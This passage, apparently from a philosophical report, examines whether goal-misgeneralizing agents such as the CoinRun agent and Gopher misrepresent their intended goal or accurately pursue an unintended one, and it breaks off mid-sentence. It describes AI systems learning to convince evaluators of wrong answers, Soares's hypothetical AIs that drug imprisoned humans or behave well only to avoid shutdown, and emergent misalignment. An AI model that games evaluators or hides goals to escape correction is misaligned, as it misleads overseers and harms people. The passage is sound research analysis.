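# Goal Misgeneralization: Misrepresentation of the Intended Goal or Accurate Pursuit of an Unintended One

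## Goal misgeneralization and what it means for a goal to be about something

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI agent stays competent in new situations but acts towards a goal its designers did not intend. AI safety researchers usually say such an agent has learned the wrong goal. One could also say it has the right goal but a wrong picture of the world. Choosing between these descriptions requires an account of what makes a goal about one thing rather than another. Philosophers of mind have worked on that question for decades, mostly using people and animals as examples.

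### The CoinRun agent

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to increase them. The agent in this example is a neural network that plays CoinRun, a simple video game, and receives the pixels of the screen as input. It starts at the left side of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 when it reaches the coin, which ends the episode. There are no other rewards.

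A program generates the levels, so the agent faces new layouts and cannot succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. But in training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably.

For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random accessible places. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained from other random starting points behaved the same way. The researchers also calculated that an agent unable to see the coin would miss it more often than the trained agent did, so the trained agent's indifference to the coin was strong but perhaps not total.

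Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to "move right" rather than to get the coin. They present this as a hypothesis and note that other goals would explain the same runs, such as heading for a tall wall that faces left. Their further experiment, with a wall the agent could pass through, favoured moving right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the behaviour slightly differently, saying that the agent went to where the coin used to be. The introduction to the original paper suggests that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new place, which sounds more like a fault of perception than a change of goal. All of these descriptions fit what the agent did in the ordinary test levels.

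CoinRun was among the first demonstrations of the problem. More recently, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, some on one object and some on two in succession. They then tested the agents off-distribution, in kinds of situations absent from training, by placing two objects in each maze, in 276 different pairings. They used the agents' choices to calculate a score for every object. In about 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Nothing in the training required such orderly preferences. Research on unintended generalization also covers language models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with emergent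 misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task makes a language model misbehave broadly. The coin agent is still the easiest case to reason about, because we know exactly what its designers rewarded and what they kept fixed.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues use the term "intended objective" for the reward the designers used. They define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent gets low reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward, which they call its "behavioural objective". They also give a formal definition, which compares how well goal-directed and undirected models predict the agent's behaviour.

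The term comes from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022). *Goal Misgeneralization* defines it for any learning system, using two other notions. A model is *capable* of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if one can view the behaviour, without any tuning, as doing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new situation, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

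One of Shah and colleagues' cases involves no reinforcement learning. They prompted Gopher, a large language model, with ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the value of each unknown. Every example contained exactly two unknowns. When given an expression with none, such as 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. They describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

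A case can count as goal misgeneralization under one definition but not the other. Suppose the test levels had put the coin on ledges too high for any jump the agent had learned, and the agent still ran to the right-hand end. It would get low reward while appearing to optimize something else, which meets Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of capability, since the agent could not have reached the coin.

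Even the original case may not meet the stricter definition. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained their own CoinRun agent and then trained helper programs to decide when an expert should take over from it. A helper that saw the screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper that saw only the agent's internal features called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% of the time without it, and its calls tended to come near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal features do not capture the coin's existence. This evidence is indirect, because the helper may have failed to use information that was there, and the agents of Langosco and colleagues did miss the coin slightly less often than agents blind to it would.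 But if the inference is right, tuning the agent to chase coins would first have to teach it to detect them, and "a little tuning" might not be enough.

Shah and colleagues add that their definition "does not require that the model has an internal representation of a goal". The definition also doesn't require the model to want anything. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) similarly say in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that their agents behave "as if" in pursuit of a goal. This approach is sensible for engineers, who can then establish goal misgeneralization by watching what an agent does. But it leaves open whether anything inside the agent functions as a desire and, if so, what it is a desire for.

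Training behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent misrepresents the intended goal or accurately pursues an unintended one. A proxy here is something that coincides with the intended goal in training but not later. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *non-distinguishing* when every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. Training on such levels provides no signal to correct an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly. Every training level in CoinRun was non-distinguishing, at least if the proxy is the spot beside the wall where the coin lay. Test levels separate the coin from the wall, but an agent that runs past the coin might still be seeking it and fail to recognize it in an unfamiliar place.

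### Incapable agents and badly written rewards

Both definitions exclude agents that fail because they act incompetently. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference between incompetent and competent failure with an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, which it could discover by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully navigated the obstacles to follow it and collected repeated penalties, although it could see the penalties. Its score was heavily negative, whereas acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. This illustrates why safety researchers worry more about competent failures than about breakdowns.

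Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward misspecification, in which the designers write down the wrong reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Those systems did well by the measure their designers had set. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how the agent scores on its training reward. An agent with a misspecified reward behaves badly but scores highly, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly. The CoinRun designers wanted the agent to collect coins and rewarded it for doing so, but it ran past the coins.

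The reward rule was therefore correct, but the agent received only rewards, not the rule itself. Each reward came when the agent had reached both the coin and the end of the level, so its reward history doesn't distinguish the two, although the rule does. Langosco and colleagues call this underspecification: many patterns explain the training data equally well, and which one a network learns depends on its built-in tendencies. Whether the rule or the reward history is the better candidate for determining what the agent's goal is about will matter a good deal for the philosophical theories.

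### Content, truth and satisfaction

Philosophers call what a mental state is about its *content*, and a belief without content could be neither true nor false. The belief that today is sunny differs in content from the belief that today is hot, and on a cold, bright day only the first is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains, whether a belief is true depends on both the state of the world and which belief it is.

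Desires have contents too. Just as a belief has truth conditions, the circumstances that would make it true, a desire has *satisfaction conditions*, the circumstances that would fulfil it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* says beliefs and desires differ in direction of fit, meaning that beliefs are supposed to conform to the world, while the world is supposed to conform to desires. A desire can be unsatisfied without any mistake. Someone who walks to a shop for milk and finds it closed has an unsatisfied desire for milk, but their only mistake was believing the shop would be open.

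Beliefs and desires produce actions together. On the most widely held theory, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Because an action depends on belief as well as desire, it does not by itself show what the person wanted. Someone who walks to a shop may want milk and believe the shop sells it, or may just want a walk of about that length.

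It is controversial whether AI systems have minds, and so whether they believe or desire anything. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) avoids the dispute by replacing beliefs and desires with less loaded counterparts, models of the world and goals. He suggests that even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. Similarly, we can use an agent's *goal state* to mean whatever inside it plays the role of a desire and steers its actions, whether or not the agent has a mind.

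Even a thermostat raises this difficulty. If a hot lamp is placed next to it in a cold room, it will switch the heating off. Its internal state misrepresents the room as warm if that state is about the temperature of the room, but if it is about the temperature of the air at the sensor, the state is accurate and the thermostat has worked correctly. The physical events are the same either way, so we can call this an error only if something determines that the state is about the room.

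### Why a theory of content must make room for error

Many philosophers think that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes this one of its criteria for saying that an internal state of a neural network represents a property. Its example is a network that judges whether two inputs are the same. If part of the network treats two different inputs as the same, it is natural to call this a misrepresentation, and it may help explain the wrong answer that follows. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation need not be a criterion, because representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. Chalmers treats the possibility of error as a condition that any adequate theory of content must meet, but doubts that it helps determine what the content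 is. Even under this weaker requirement, anyone who holds that the CoinRun agent is mistaken about the coin needs a theory on which such a mistake is possible.

Simple theories don't meet this demand. Suppose a state represents whatever causes it, so that it means "cat" if and only if a cat causes it every time it occurs. Now Joan sees a small fox in poor light and takes it for a cat. The fox has caused the state, so on this theory the state never meant "cat". It meant something like "cat or small fox", and Joan was right. Whatever causes the state becomes part of its meaning, so the state can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

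David Papineau, in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, shows that the same problem arises for desires if we say a desire is for whatever it brings about. Desires bring about unintended consequences as well as the things people want, so this theory would make every side effect part of what the person desired.

The CoinRun agent sometimes reaches the right-hand wall and sometimes gets stuck or dies on the way. If its goal state were directed at whatever that state brings about, its goal would be to reach the wall, get stuck or die, and it could never fail. Nobody describes the agent like that. But excluding death from the satisfaction condition requires a principle that separates what the goal state is for from what merely results from it, and that principle would also have to determine whether the wall or the coin belongs in the condition.

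## The two readings and where each puts the mistake

Each reading of the CoinRun agent amounts to a short argument. On the misrepresentation reading, the agent still has the coin as its goal:

1. The agent's goal state is about the coin.
2. In the test levels, the goal state steers the agent past the coin to a place with no coin.
3. If an agent could easily reach what its goal is about, wants nothing else more, and still goes elsewhere, it has got something wrong.
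4. So the agent is in error.

On the different-goal reading, the agent has acquired another goal in training:

1. The agent's goal state is about the end of the level.
2. In the test levels, the goal state steers the agent to the end of the level.
3. An agent that reaches what its goal is about has made no error in pursuing it.
4. So the agent is not in error.

Premise 2 is true in both arguments, and its two versions describe the same run, because the end of the level is the place with no coin. Premise 3 of the misrepresentation argument needs care, because people often fail to get what they want without being wrong about anything. A footballer who hits the post may have judged everything correctly but kicked badly. Clumsiness doesn't explain the CoinRun agent's failure, though. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, show a standard agent that has passed the coin and is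 jumping repeatedly against the right-hand wall, with the coin still on screen behind it.

So the dispute is about premise 1. The agent is mistaken if its goal state is about the coin, but not if it is about the end of the level. Watching more runs of the same kind would only confirm premise 2 again.

Even if the different-goal argument is right and the agent made no error in pursuing its goal, its network could still be wrong about other things, and in one respect it was. The network of Langosco and colleagues had a part that chooses actions and another, called the critic, that estimates how much reward is still to come. When they showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In a test level with no coin at the end, a high estimate there is false, since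 no reward is coming. But the algorithm uses the critic only during training, not to choose actions in the test, so this error can't be what sends the agent past the coin.

### Whether a goal can be mistaken

Summarising the misrepresentation reading as "the agent's goal misrepresents the target" is ambiguous, because a desire is not itself true or false. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote her point that if the list and the purchases disagree, the mistake is "in the man's performance" and not in the list. If the detective's notes and the purchases disagree, the mistake is in the notes. Sobel and Copp criticise attempts to define belief and desire by this contrast, but accepting the example does not require accepting the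 definition.

A goal is like a shopping list in that it can go unsatisfied but can't be false. So someone who says that a goal misrepresents its target must mean something else, and they could mean at least three things. They may mean that the agent has a false belief, which it acts on together with the goal. They may mean that the goal includes a representation of its target, as the list includes the word "butter", and that the agent applies this representation to the wrong things. Or they may only mean that the agent's goal is not the one its designers wanted. In that last case, the agent might see the world accurately, and its goal is wrong only by the designers' standard.

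### Four possible faults

The man with the list might come home without butter for several reasons. He may have gone to the shelf where the shop used to keep it, or failed to recognize it in its new wrapper. He may use the word "butter" for margarine as well. Or he may never look at the list, and instead walk the same route through the shop every Saturday and pick up whatever is at the end, which until this week was butter. Each of these explanations has a counterpart in the CoinRun agent, and not all of them count as misrepresentation.

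The first counterpart is a false belief about where the coin is. This is plainly misrepresentation, though the mistake is in a belief and not in the goal. Such a belief could produce the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent values a coin at 10 and gives probability *p* to the coin's being at the end of the level and 1 − *p* to its being at some nearer spot. Ignoring the effort of getting there, going to the end is worth 10*p* and going to the nearer spot is worth 10(1 − *p*), so the agent goes to the end whenever *p* is above one half. An agent that values the end of the level at 10 and coins at nothing goes there whatever *p* is, so the two agents behave identically whenever *p* is above one half.

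People face the same ambiguity when they interpret each other. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers someone who takes a long route to a vegetarian café in a neighbourhood where the noodle shop is closed. This person may have wanted the café and avoided the direct route because it passed a tempting doughnut shop, or they may have wanted noodles and not known the noodle shop was closed. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers beliefs and preferences together. If it assumed that the person strongly believed the noodle shop was open, a liking for noodles best explained the path. If it assumed that they did not, the path gave no information about whether they liked noodles. Volunteers who judged such paths also saw several possible explanations.

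The networks of Langosco and colleagues had no memory and saw one frame at a time, so the CoinRun agent could not recall where it had found earlier coins. Its false belief would have to be of an odd kind, a standing assumption built into its weights that coins are at the end of levels, and this assumption would have to outweigh a coin in plain view. Trinh and colleagues report a possible sign of such a belief. Their agent's choice of action tended to be most uncertain when it reached the far right wall, and was rarely uncertain when it met the coin on the way. They suggest that the agent may realize at the wall that there is no coin to be found. But in training the episode ended at that spot, so the agent had no practice in what to do after arriving, and we would expect it to be uncertain there whichever goal it had.

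The second possible fault is a failure to recognize the coin. This is misrepresentation if some internal state falsely classifies the coin as scenery. If nothing inside the agent responds to the coin, the agent is ignorant of it but not wrong about it. Trinh and colleagues' evidence that their agent's features do not capture the coin suggests ignorance. It also weakens the case that the goal state is about the coin. People can want to get rid of radon, a gas they can't see or smell, because they have heard of it and can buy a detector. An agent with no internal trace of coins has no such indirect link to them. Its only link is that coins earned it reward in training, so the claim that its goal is about coins requires a theory of content on which that link is enough.

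An agent that fails to recognise an object can look as if it has a different goal. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went for the gem, apparently because its goal was based on colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the agent's input. The software shrank each picture from 512 to 64 pixels a side, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time, so the agent may sometimes have missed the line because it could not see it. But when they built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, the first agent they trained there also preferred the yellow gem, so invisibility does not fully explain the preference.

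Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained many more agents, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. An agent receives the screen as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A yellow object shows up in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one. When the choice was between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the green line, which looked like a preference for shape. When it was between a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the apparent preference for colour or shape came mostly from which grid an agent happened to rely on. This explanation did not fit perfectly, since an agent's choice between the red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how agents chose between the gem and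 the red line, and one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

This experiment leads to the third possible fault, a concept whose extension (the set of things it applies to) is wrong. Suppose an agent finds its target using the red grid alone and runs to a red gem. One could say that its concept is of yellow lines and that it has mistaken the gem for one. One could also say that its concept is of things that are bright in the red grid, which would include the gem. Only the first description makes this a misrepresentation. On the second, the extension is "wrong" only in that the designers intended a different one. Examining the detector more closely would not tell us which description to choose, because it works the same way on both. As with Joan's fox, we cannot always tell bad recognition from a different concept without first settling what the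 concept is about.

Some researchers describe the CoinRun agent in terms of its concepts. Armstrong and colleagues attribute its failure to training data that do not "nail down the real intended goal". As a remedy, they propose an algorithm that uses unfamiliar levels to generate two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for going right, that both fit the training levels. On this description, the problem is that training left a concept unfinished. The essay *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* goes further and objects to the word "misgeneralization" itself, partly because an agent cannot misapply a concept it never had.

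The fourth possibility is that the agent has no representation of a goal, only behaviour that fits one. That behaviour might be a large set of reactions, such as jumping at ledges and otherwise pressing right. Armstrong and colleagues wrote a baseline program that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right. It got the coin in 55.50% of test levels, against 59.13% for the trained agent, and they attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Nothing in the baseline program represents the end of the level, although its behaviour fits the goal of going there. If the trained agent is a more elaborate version of such a program, premise 1 is false in both arguments, and the agent is neither misrepresenting anything nor accurately pursuing an unintended goal.

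If the agent has a false belief about the coin's location or mistakes the coin for something else, that is misrepresentation. If its concept has an unintended extension, the case fits the different-goal reading, provided the concept really has that extension. If the agent has no goal representation, neither reading is correct.

### How definitions build in an answer

Langosco and colleagues use the vocabulary of both readings within a few lines. They give the agent that "might not recognize the coin" as an example of one that "pursues a goal other than the training reward", but an agent can fail to recognize a coin and still want one. In the caption to their first figure, they write that the agent's "goal of collecting coins" does not generalize, which suggests that it had that goal to begin with.

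Langosco and colleagues divide an agent's competence into its understanding of how the environment works, which they count as capability, and its understanding of the reward function, which they count as its goal. A reward function assigns a number to each situation. An agent that wants coins but recognizes them only beside the end wall, and an agent that wants to be beside the end wall, both act as if that place had a high number and other places a low one. In this formalism they have the same behavioural objective, so Langosco and colleagues did not need to choose between the two descriptions. The formalism is suitable for predicting where the agent will go, but it can't be used as evidence that the agent has a different goal rather than poor recognition.

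Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make the assumption explicit in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which studies how to train AI systems to report their beliefs honestly. They represent the environment with one causal model and the agent's beliefs about it with another, so the agent can be wrong about the world. But they assume that the agent "is not mistaken about what it observes". If the agent observes the coin's position, it therefore can't be mistaken about where the coin is. They define an agent as misgeneralizing if it acts optimally for the training objective in training, but in new situations acts optimally for some other objective and does very badly on the original one. An agent that wants the coin, wrongly assumes it is at the end, and gets there as efficiently as possible would satisfy this definition. Friedl and colleagues would describe it as pursuing the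 wrong goal, although its goal, getting the coin, is the right one.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, try to work out an agent's intentions from its behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer have reason to act as it does once the outcome was guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were certain to grow regardless. Ward and colleagues apply this to CoinRun. When the experimenters guaranteed the agent the coin by putting it directly in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end of the level, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

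The conclusion about the first agent depends on what it believes. Suppose someone secretly installs an irrigation system under Alice's plants. She keeps watering them because she doesn't know about it, and it would be wrong to infer that she never cared whether they grew. Similarly, an agent with a coin in front of it will treat the coin as guaranteed only if it recognizes the coin. Ward and colleagues state that their method assumes the observer and the agent share a model of the environment, and they prove that the behavioural test matches their belief-based definition for agents that choose optimally under every change to the environment. But the two readings disagree about whether the CoinRun agent has an accurate model of where the coin is, so someone who accepts the misrepresentation reading will reject the assumption.

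In one case from their experiments with the language model GPT-4, the test fails in the opposite direction. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would know how to make explosives. A likelier explanation is that the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about. That sentence was supposed to fix an outcome, but it also changed the information the model was acting on.

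The different-goal reading may still be true. For the CoinRun agent it is arguably simpler, since it doesn't require the agent to keep an assumption about where the coin is even when it sees the coin elsewhere. But its defenders have to argue for it, and they can't do so with a definition or test that presupposes accurate beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the further worry that different attributions of belief may yield the same predictions in every situation we care about, with no "ground truth" about which is correct.

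### The model that asked "What's 6?"

The arithmetic dialogues of Shah and colleagues show the same ambiguity in a language model, with no reward involved. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher ten examples, each with two unknowns, and tried 100 randomly generated prompts using numbers from −9 to 9. Gopher coped with new expressions containing one or three unknowns, asking for the values it needed. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" The prompt allowed for zero or more unknown variables, so an expression without any was a legitimate request.

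On a misrepresentation reading, Gopher has the intended goal of working out the value and asking only for what it needs, but it has misclassified 6 as an unknown. If it were generally bad at telling numbers from unknowns, it should also ask about 2 and about the numbers that appear alongside letters in other expressions. Its success with one and three unknowns counts against this, so the misclassification would have to happen only when there are no letters. All ten examples contained unknowns, so Gopher might have falsely assumed that every expression does and settled on 6 as the best candidate. This would be similar to the assumption that coins are always at the end of the level.

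On the different-goal reading, Gopher aims to ask at least one question before answering, as Shah and colleagues describe it. It should then ask a needless question when there are no unknowns and behave normally when there are one or more, because the necessary questions already fulfil the aim. This reading fits the results with less adjustment. But it doesn't explain why Gopher asked about 6 rather than, say, whether the user was ready, unless the aim is specifically to ask for a value.

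The two readings also differ on what should happen if the user says beforehand that 6 and 2 are ordinary numbers. Gopher should no longer ask its question if it had misclassified 6, but it should still ask, perhaps in another form, if it was aiming to ask something.

Even if Gopher still asked the question, a defender of the misrepresentation reading could reply that Gopher wants to do what the user wants and falsely believes that the user wants a question every time. Asking would then be a means to the intended goal. Almost any apparent case of a different goal, including the coin agent's, can be explained this way, by treating the proxy as a means and adding a false belief that connects it to what the designers wanted. But the added belief should also affect the system's behaviour elsewhere. If its only effect is the behaviour it was introduced to explain, there is little reason to think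 the system has it.

Gopher may also have had neither goal. Its training taught it to continue text, and in all ten examples the computer's first line asks for a value. Gopher could produce "What's 6?" after "6 + 2" by continuing that pattern, without aiming to ask questions or judging that 6 is unknown. This possibility is more serious for Gopher than for the CoinRun agent, whose weights changed over millions of steps in response to rewards for reaching coins. The ten dialogues changed none of Gopher's weights and gave it no rewards. If Gopher had a goal in these conversations, that goal came from some combination of its earlier training on text, ten examples that fit both goals equally well, and a written instruction that favours the intended goal.

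## Wrong by whose standard

Langosco and colleagues say on their slides that a misgeneralizing agent "pursues the wrong goal", and their paper's abstract describes an agent that competently avoids obstacles but goes "to the wrong place". A goal or a place can only be wrong by some standard. The "mis" in "misgeneralization" could mean that the agent has made a mistake, or only that its designers didn't get what they wanted.

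### Soares's two AIs

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the term in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023). He imagines two AIs that behave the same way in training, telling people jokes, buying them flowers and listening when they need to talk. One cares about making people happy, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is more capable, it locks each person in a separate, heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. The other has a mixture of drives, such as desires for energy and memory, that happened to balance out at kind behaviour in training, though it was never trying to make people happy. Deployment upsets the balance, and the AI uses most of the universe for things that involve little happiness.

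Soares thinks people often conflate these cases or overlook one of them. The designers of the opiate AI needed to give it a concept that matched theirs even in extreme cases, whereas the designers of the AI with balanced drives needed to make it care about one concept in the first place. He doesn't claim that every failure is one or the other. An AI might care about something else entirely and behave well only because it expects people to shut it down otherwise. An AI might also have both faults, and spend most of its resources on energy and memory and a small part on drugged humans.

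Soares finds "misgeneralization" misleading in both cases, but more so for the AI with balanced drives, which he compares to a primate. Natural selection favoured animals with high inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on copies of their genes, including through relatives). The primate that became clever enough to invent condoms wanted things like sex and food, which in its ancestors' surroundings usually led to descendants. It had not stretched a concept of fitness too far, because it "didn't even really have that concept to misgeneralize", and any traces of the concept it did have were not guiding its choices.

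The CoinRun agent may be like the primate. If Trinh and colleagues are right that their agent's internal features don't capture the coin, it has no concept of a coin to misapply. A large language model is less like the primate because it learned from text full of its designers' concepts, although a model can have a concept without being guided by it.

The opiate AI is harder to classify than Soares's description suggests. He says it has the wrong concept of happiness. This could mean that its concept is of happiness but it wrongly classifies drugged prisoners as happy. It could also mean that its concept is of something else, which one commenter calls "shmappiness" and which the AI correctly attributes to drugged prisoners. Another commenter felt that it mattered whether people in such cells would in fact be happy. If they would, the AI could have our concept and apply it correctly, and our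 complaint would be that we want other things besides happiness.

### Replies to Soares

The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that he and Soares were using both parts of the word "misgeneralization" differently. As Byrnes reads him, Soares thinks of generalizing as a mental act, and of misgeneralizing as doing it badly by the agent's own standard, or perhaps by some objective one. Byrnes uses "generalization" for however an agent ends up acting in some situations after getting rewards in others. He uses "mis" to express the programmer's verdict. A programmer whose software does something other than what she expected will say that it "did the wrong thing", but she need not think that it made a mistake in its reasoning.

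Another commenter accepted this analysis but disliked the word "misgeneralization", because it suggests there is a natural, correct way to generalize. They compared Byrnes's usage to "misbehave" rather than "misfire". (A child who misbehaves may have done exactly what he meant to do.) They proposed "malgeneralization" for a result that somebody dislikes but that isn't incorrect, though they worried that people would read it as "malicious generalization". Byrnes was not convinced it would be an improvement.

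One reply suggests that the correct generalization is an ideal implementation of the training objective, which training should produce given unlimited data and time. On this view, an agent misgeneralizes if training stops short and leaves it with something else. The same commenter sees a problem with this standard, because many objectives make no sense beyond the kind of data they were defined on. For instance, the objective of predicting the next word of human writing is defined only where there are humans writing.

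In CoinRun, even unlimited data would favour pursuing the coin over moving right only if some levels placed the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end. In those levels, the reward rule would determine which solution was correct, so this proposal amounts to judging the agent by the reward rule.

One commenter defends the term differently, saying that only a *behavioural goal* misgeneralizes, a goal we can ascribe to a system to model its behaviour accurately. The commenter thinks the term was meant to avoid difficult questions about what a system wants, partly because people in machine learning are averse to philosophy. In training, we could model the CoinRun agent as trying to get the coin, to reach the right-hand side, or to maximize its reward. When the coin is elsewhere, we can no longer model it as trying to get the coin. The commenter compares this to an image classifier that was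 meant to recognize huskies but learned to recognize snow. We can describe the classifier as detecting huskies until we show it a husky on grass.

This defence makes the term usable without a theory of content, but it also changes what has gone wrong. The agent has the same weights and chooses actions in the same way in the test as at the end of training. The description "it is trying to get the coin" fitted the training levels but not the new ones, so someone who relied on it would have made a bad prediction. If anything has generalized badly, it is the observer's model of the agent, and we can say this without deciding whether the agent is mistaken about anything.

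One commenter doubted that Soares's two cases differ in kind. In both, the AI got a wrong goal, and the difference between one clean concept and "a thousand shards of desire" seems "only quantitative". Whether a goal counts as one clean concept also depends on the concepts we use to describe it. A desire for coins looks simple to us because we have a word for coins, but someone without the word might describe it as a combination of desires about colour, shape and size.

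This objection is right about the number of drives, but Soares's primate example doesn't depend on that number. An AI with a single drive for the sound of laughter might have no concept of happiness. It would have one clear goal but, like the primate, no concept of what its designers wanted. Soares's cases differ in whether the AI has a concept of happiness that it could get wrong. The objection does show that this distinction is hard to draw, because a faulty concept of happiness may also be a perfectly good concept of shmappiness.

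A member of Langosco's team also replied to Soares and sorted the cases the opposite way. If an AI rewarded for making people happy does so with heroin, it is still doing well by its training objective, so this team member would call the reward misspecified. They would keep "misgeneralization" for the AI with balanced drives, the case Soares thinks the word fits worst.

### Three standards

The participants in this discussion judged the AIs by different standards. Byrnes used the *designer's intention*, which is what the designers wanted the agent to do. The member of Langosco's team used the *reward rule*, which is the standard of how much reward the rule would give the agent's behaviour in the new situation. Soares used the *agent's own content*, and only an error by this standard is misrepresentation. The agent makes such an error if the world is not as its own representations present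 it, for instance if it takes something to be a coin that isn't one.

An agent can fail by any of these standards while meeting the others. Suppose the designers want an agent to collect coins, but a bug in their code rewards it only for coins in the lower half of the screen, where all the training coins were. An agent that fetches a coin from a high ledge does what its designers wanted but gets no reward. Conversely, the AI systems that learned to convince evaluators of wrong answers earned rewards without doing what their designers wanted.

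An agent could fail only by the standard of its own content. Suppose it is trying to reach the end wall but mistakes a nearer wall for it, stops there, and happens to touch a coin. It gets the coin, as its designers wanted, and receives the full reward, but it is wrong about where it is. The real CoinRun agent fails by the standards of its designers' intention and the reward rule. The two readings differ on whether it also fails by the standard of its own content.

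Soares's primate has no designer, so it can't violate a designer's intention. We can treat natural selection as something like a reward rule, and by that rule using a condom is often a failure. But the primate's brain also reinforces behaviour during its lifetime, and sex with a condom is usually rewarding. So when more than one process has shaped an agent, we must specify which process we mean before judging the agent by "the reward rule".

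The reward function is also a weaker standard than it appears. In the paper's formalism, a reward function *R*: *S* × *A* × *S* → ℝ takes a situation, an action and the situation that follows, and returns a number. The member of Langosco's team who answered Soares called their own definition "flawed in many ways" and gave two reasons. The first was that an agent's inner goal may be a different type of thing from a reward function, because the agent might model a world that extends beyond the situations in *S*. The second was that it is "generally sketchy" to apply a reward function outside the situations it was used in. They didn't know of a definition without similarly large flaws.

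How much the second reason matters depends on the rule. The CoinRun program checks whether the agent has touched the coin, which works wherever the coin is. If a person had instead pressed a button whenever the agent seemed to be doing well, there might be no fact about what reward the rule gives in kinds of levels they never saw.

The first reason is related to a more general claim in *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization*. The framework distinguishes the objective used to train a system from any objective that the trained system pursues. The essay argues that these are always different types of thing, so one can't "agree" with the other, and that anyone who trains such a system has to accept that it pursues an objective they did not explicitly design.

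That conclusion is too strong if "agree" just means "favour the same outcomes". A shopping list and a till receipt are different types of thing, but we can check whether they match. But the difference in type does mean that we can't infer an agent's goal directly from its reward rule. We need to say which outcomes would satisfy the goal before we can compare them with the outcomes the rule rewards.

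### The twin agents

The following thought experiment was invented for this report. It separates the agent from the standards other people apply to it.

Ada wants an agent that collects coins. She trains it on the original CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, and writes a rule that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode when the agent touches the coin. Ben wants an agent that gets to the end of the level. He trains on the same levels, coins included, but his rule gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode when the agent reaches the spot beside the end wall. In every training level the coin fills that spot, so an agent touches the coin exactly when it reaches the spot, and the two rules give the same reward at the same time.

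Ada and Ben also use the same network, the same training algorithm and the same random seed, and their computers repeat calculations exactly. Let *w*₀ be the network's starting weights, and let *U* be the procedure that updates them. After the first batch of play, the new weights are

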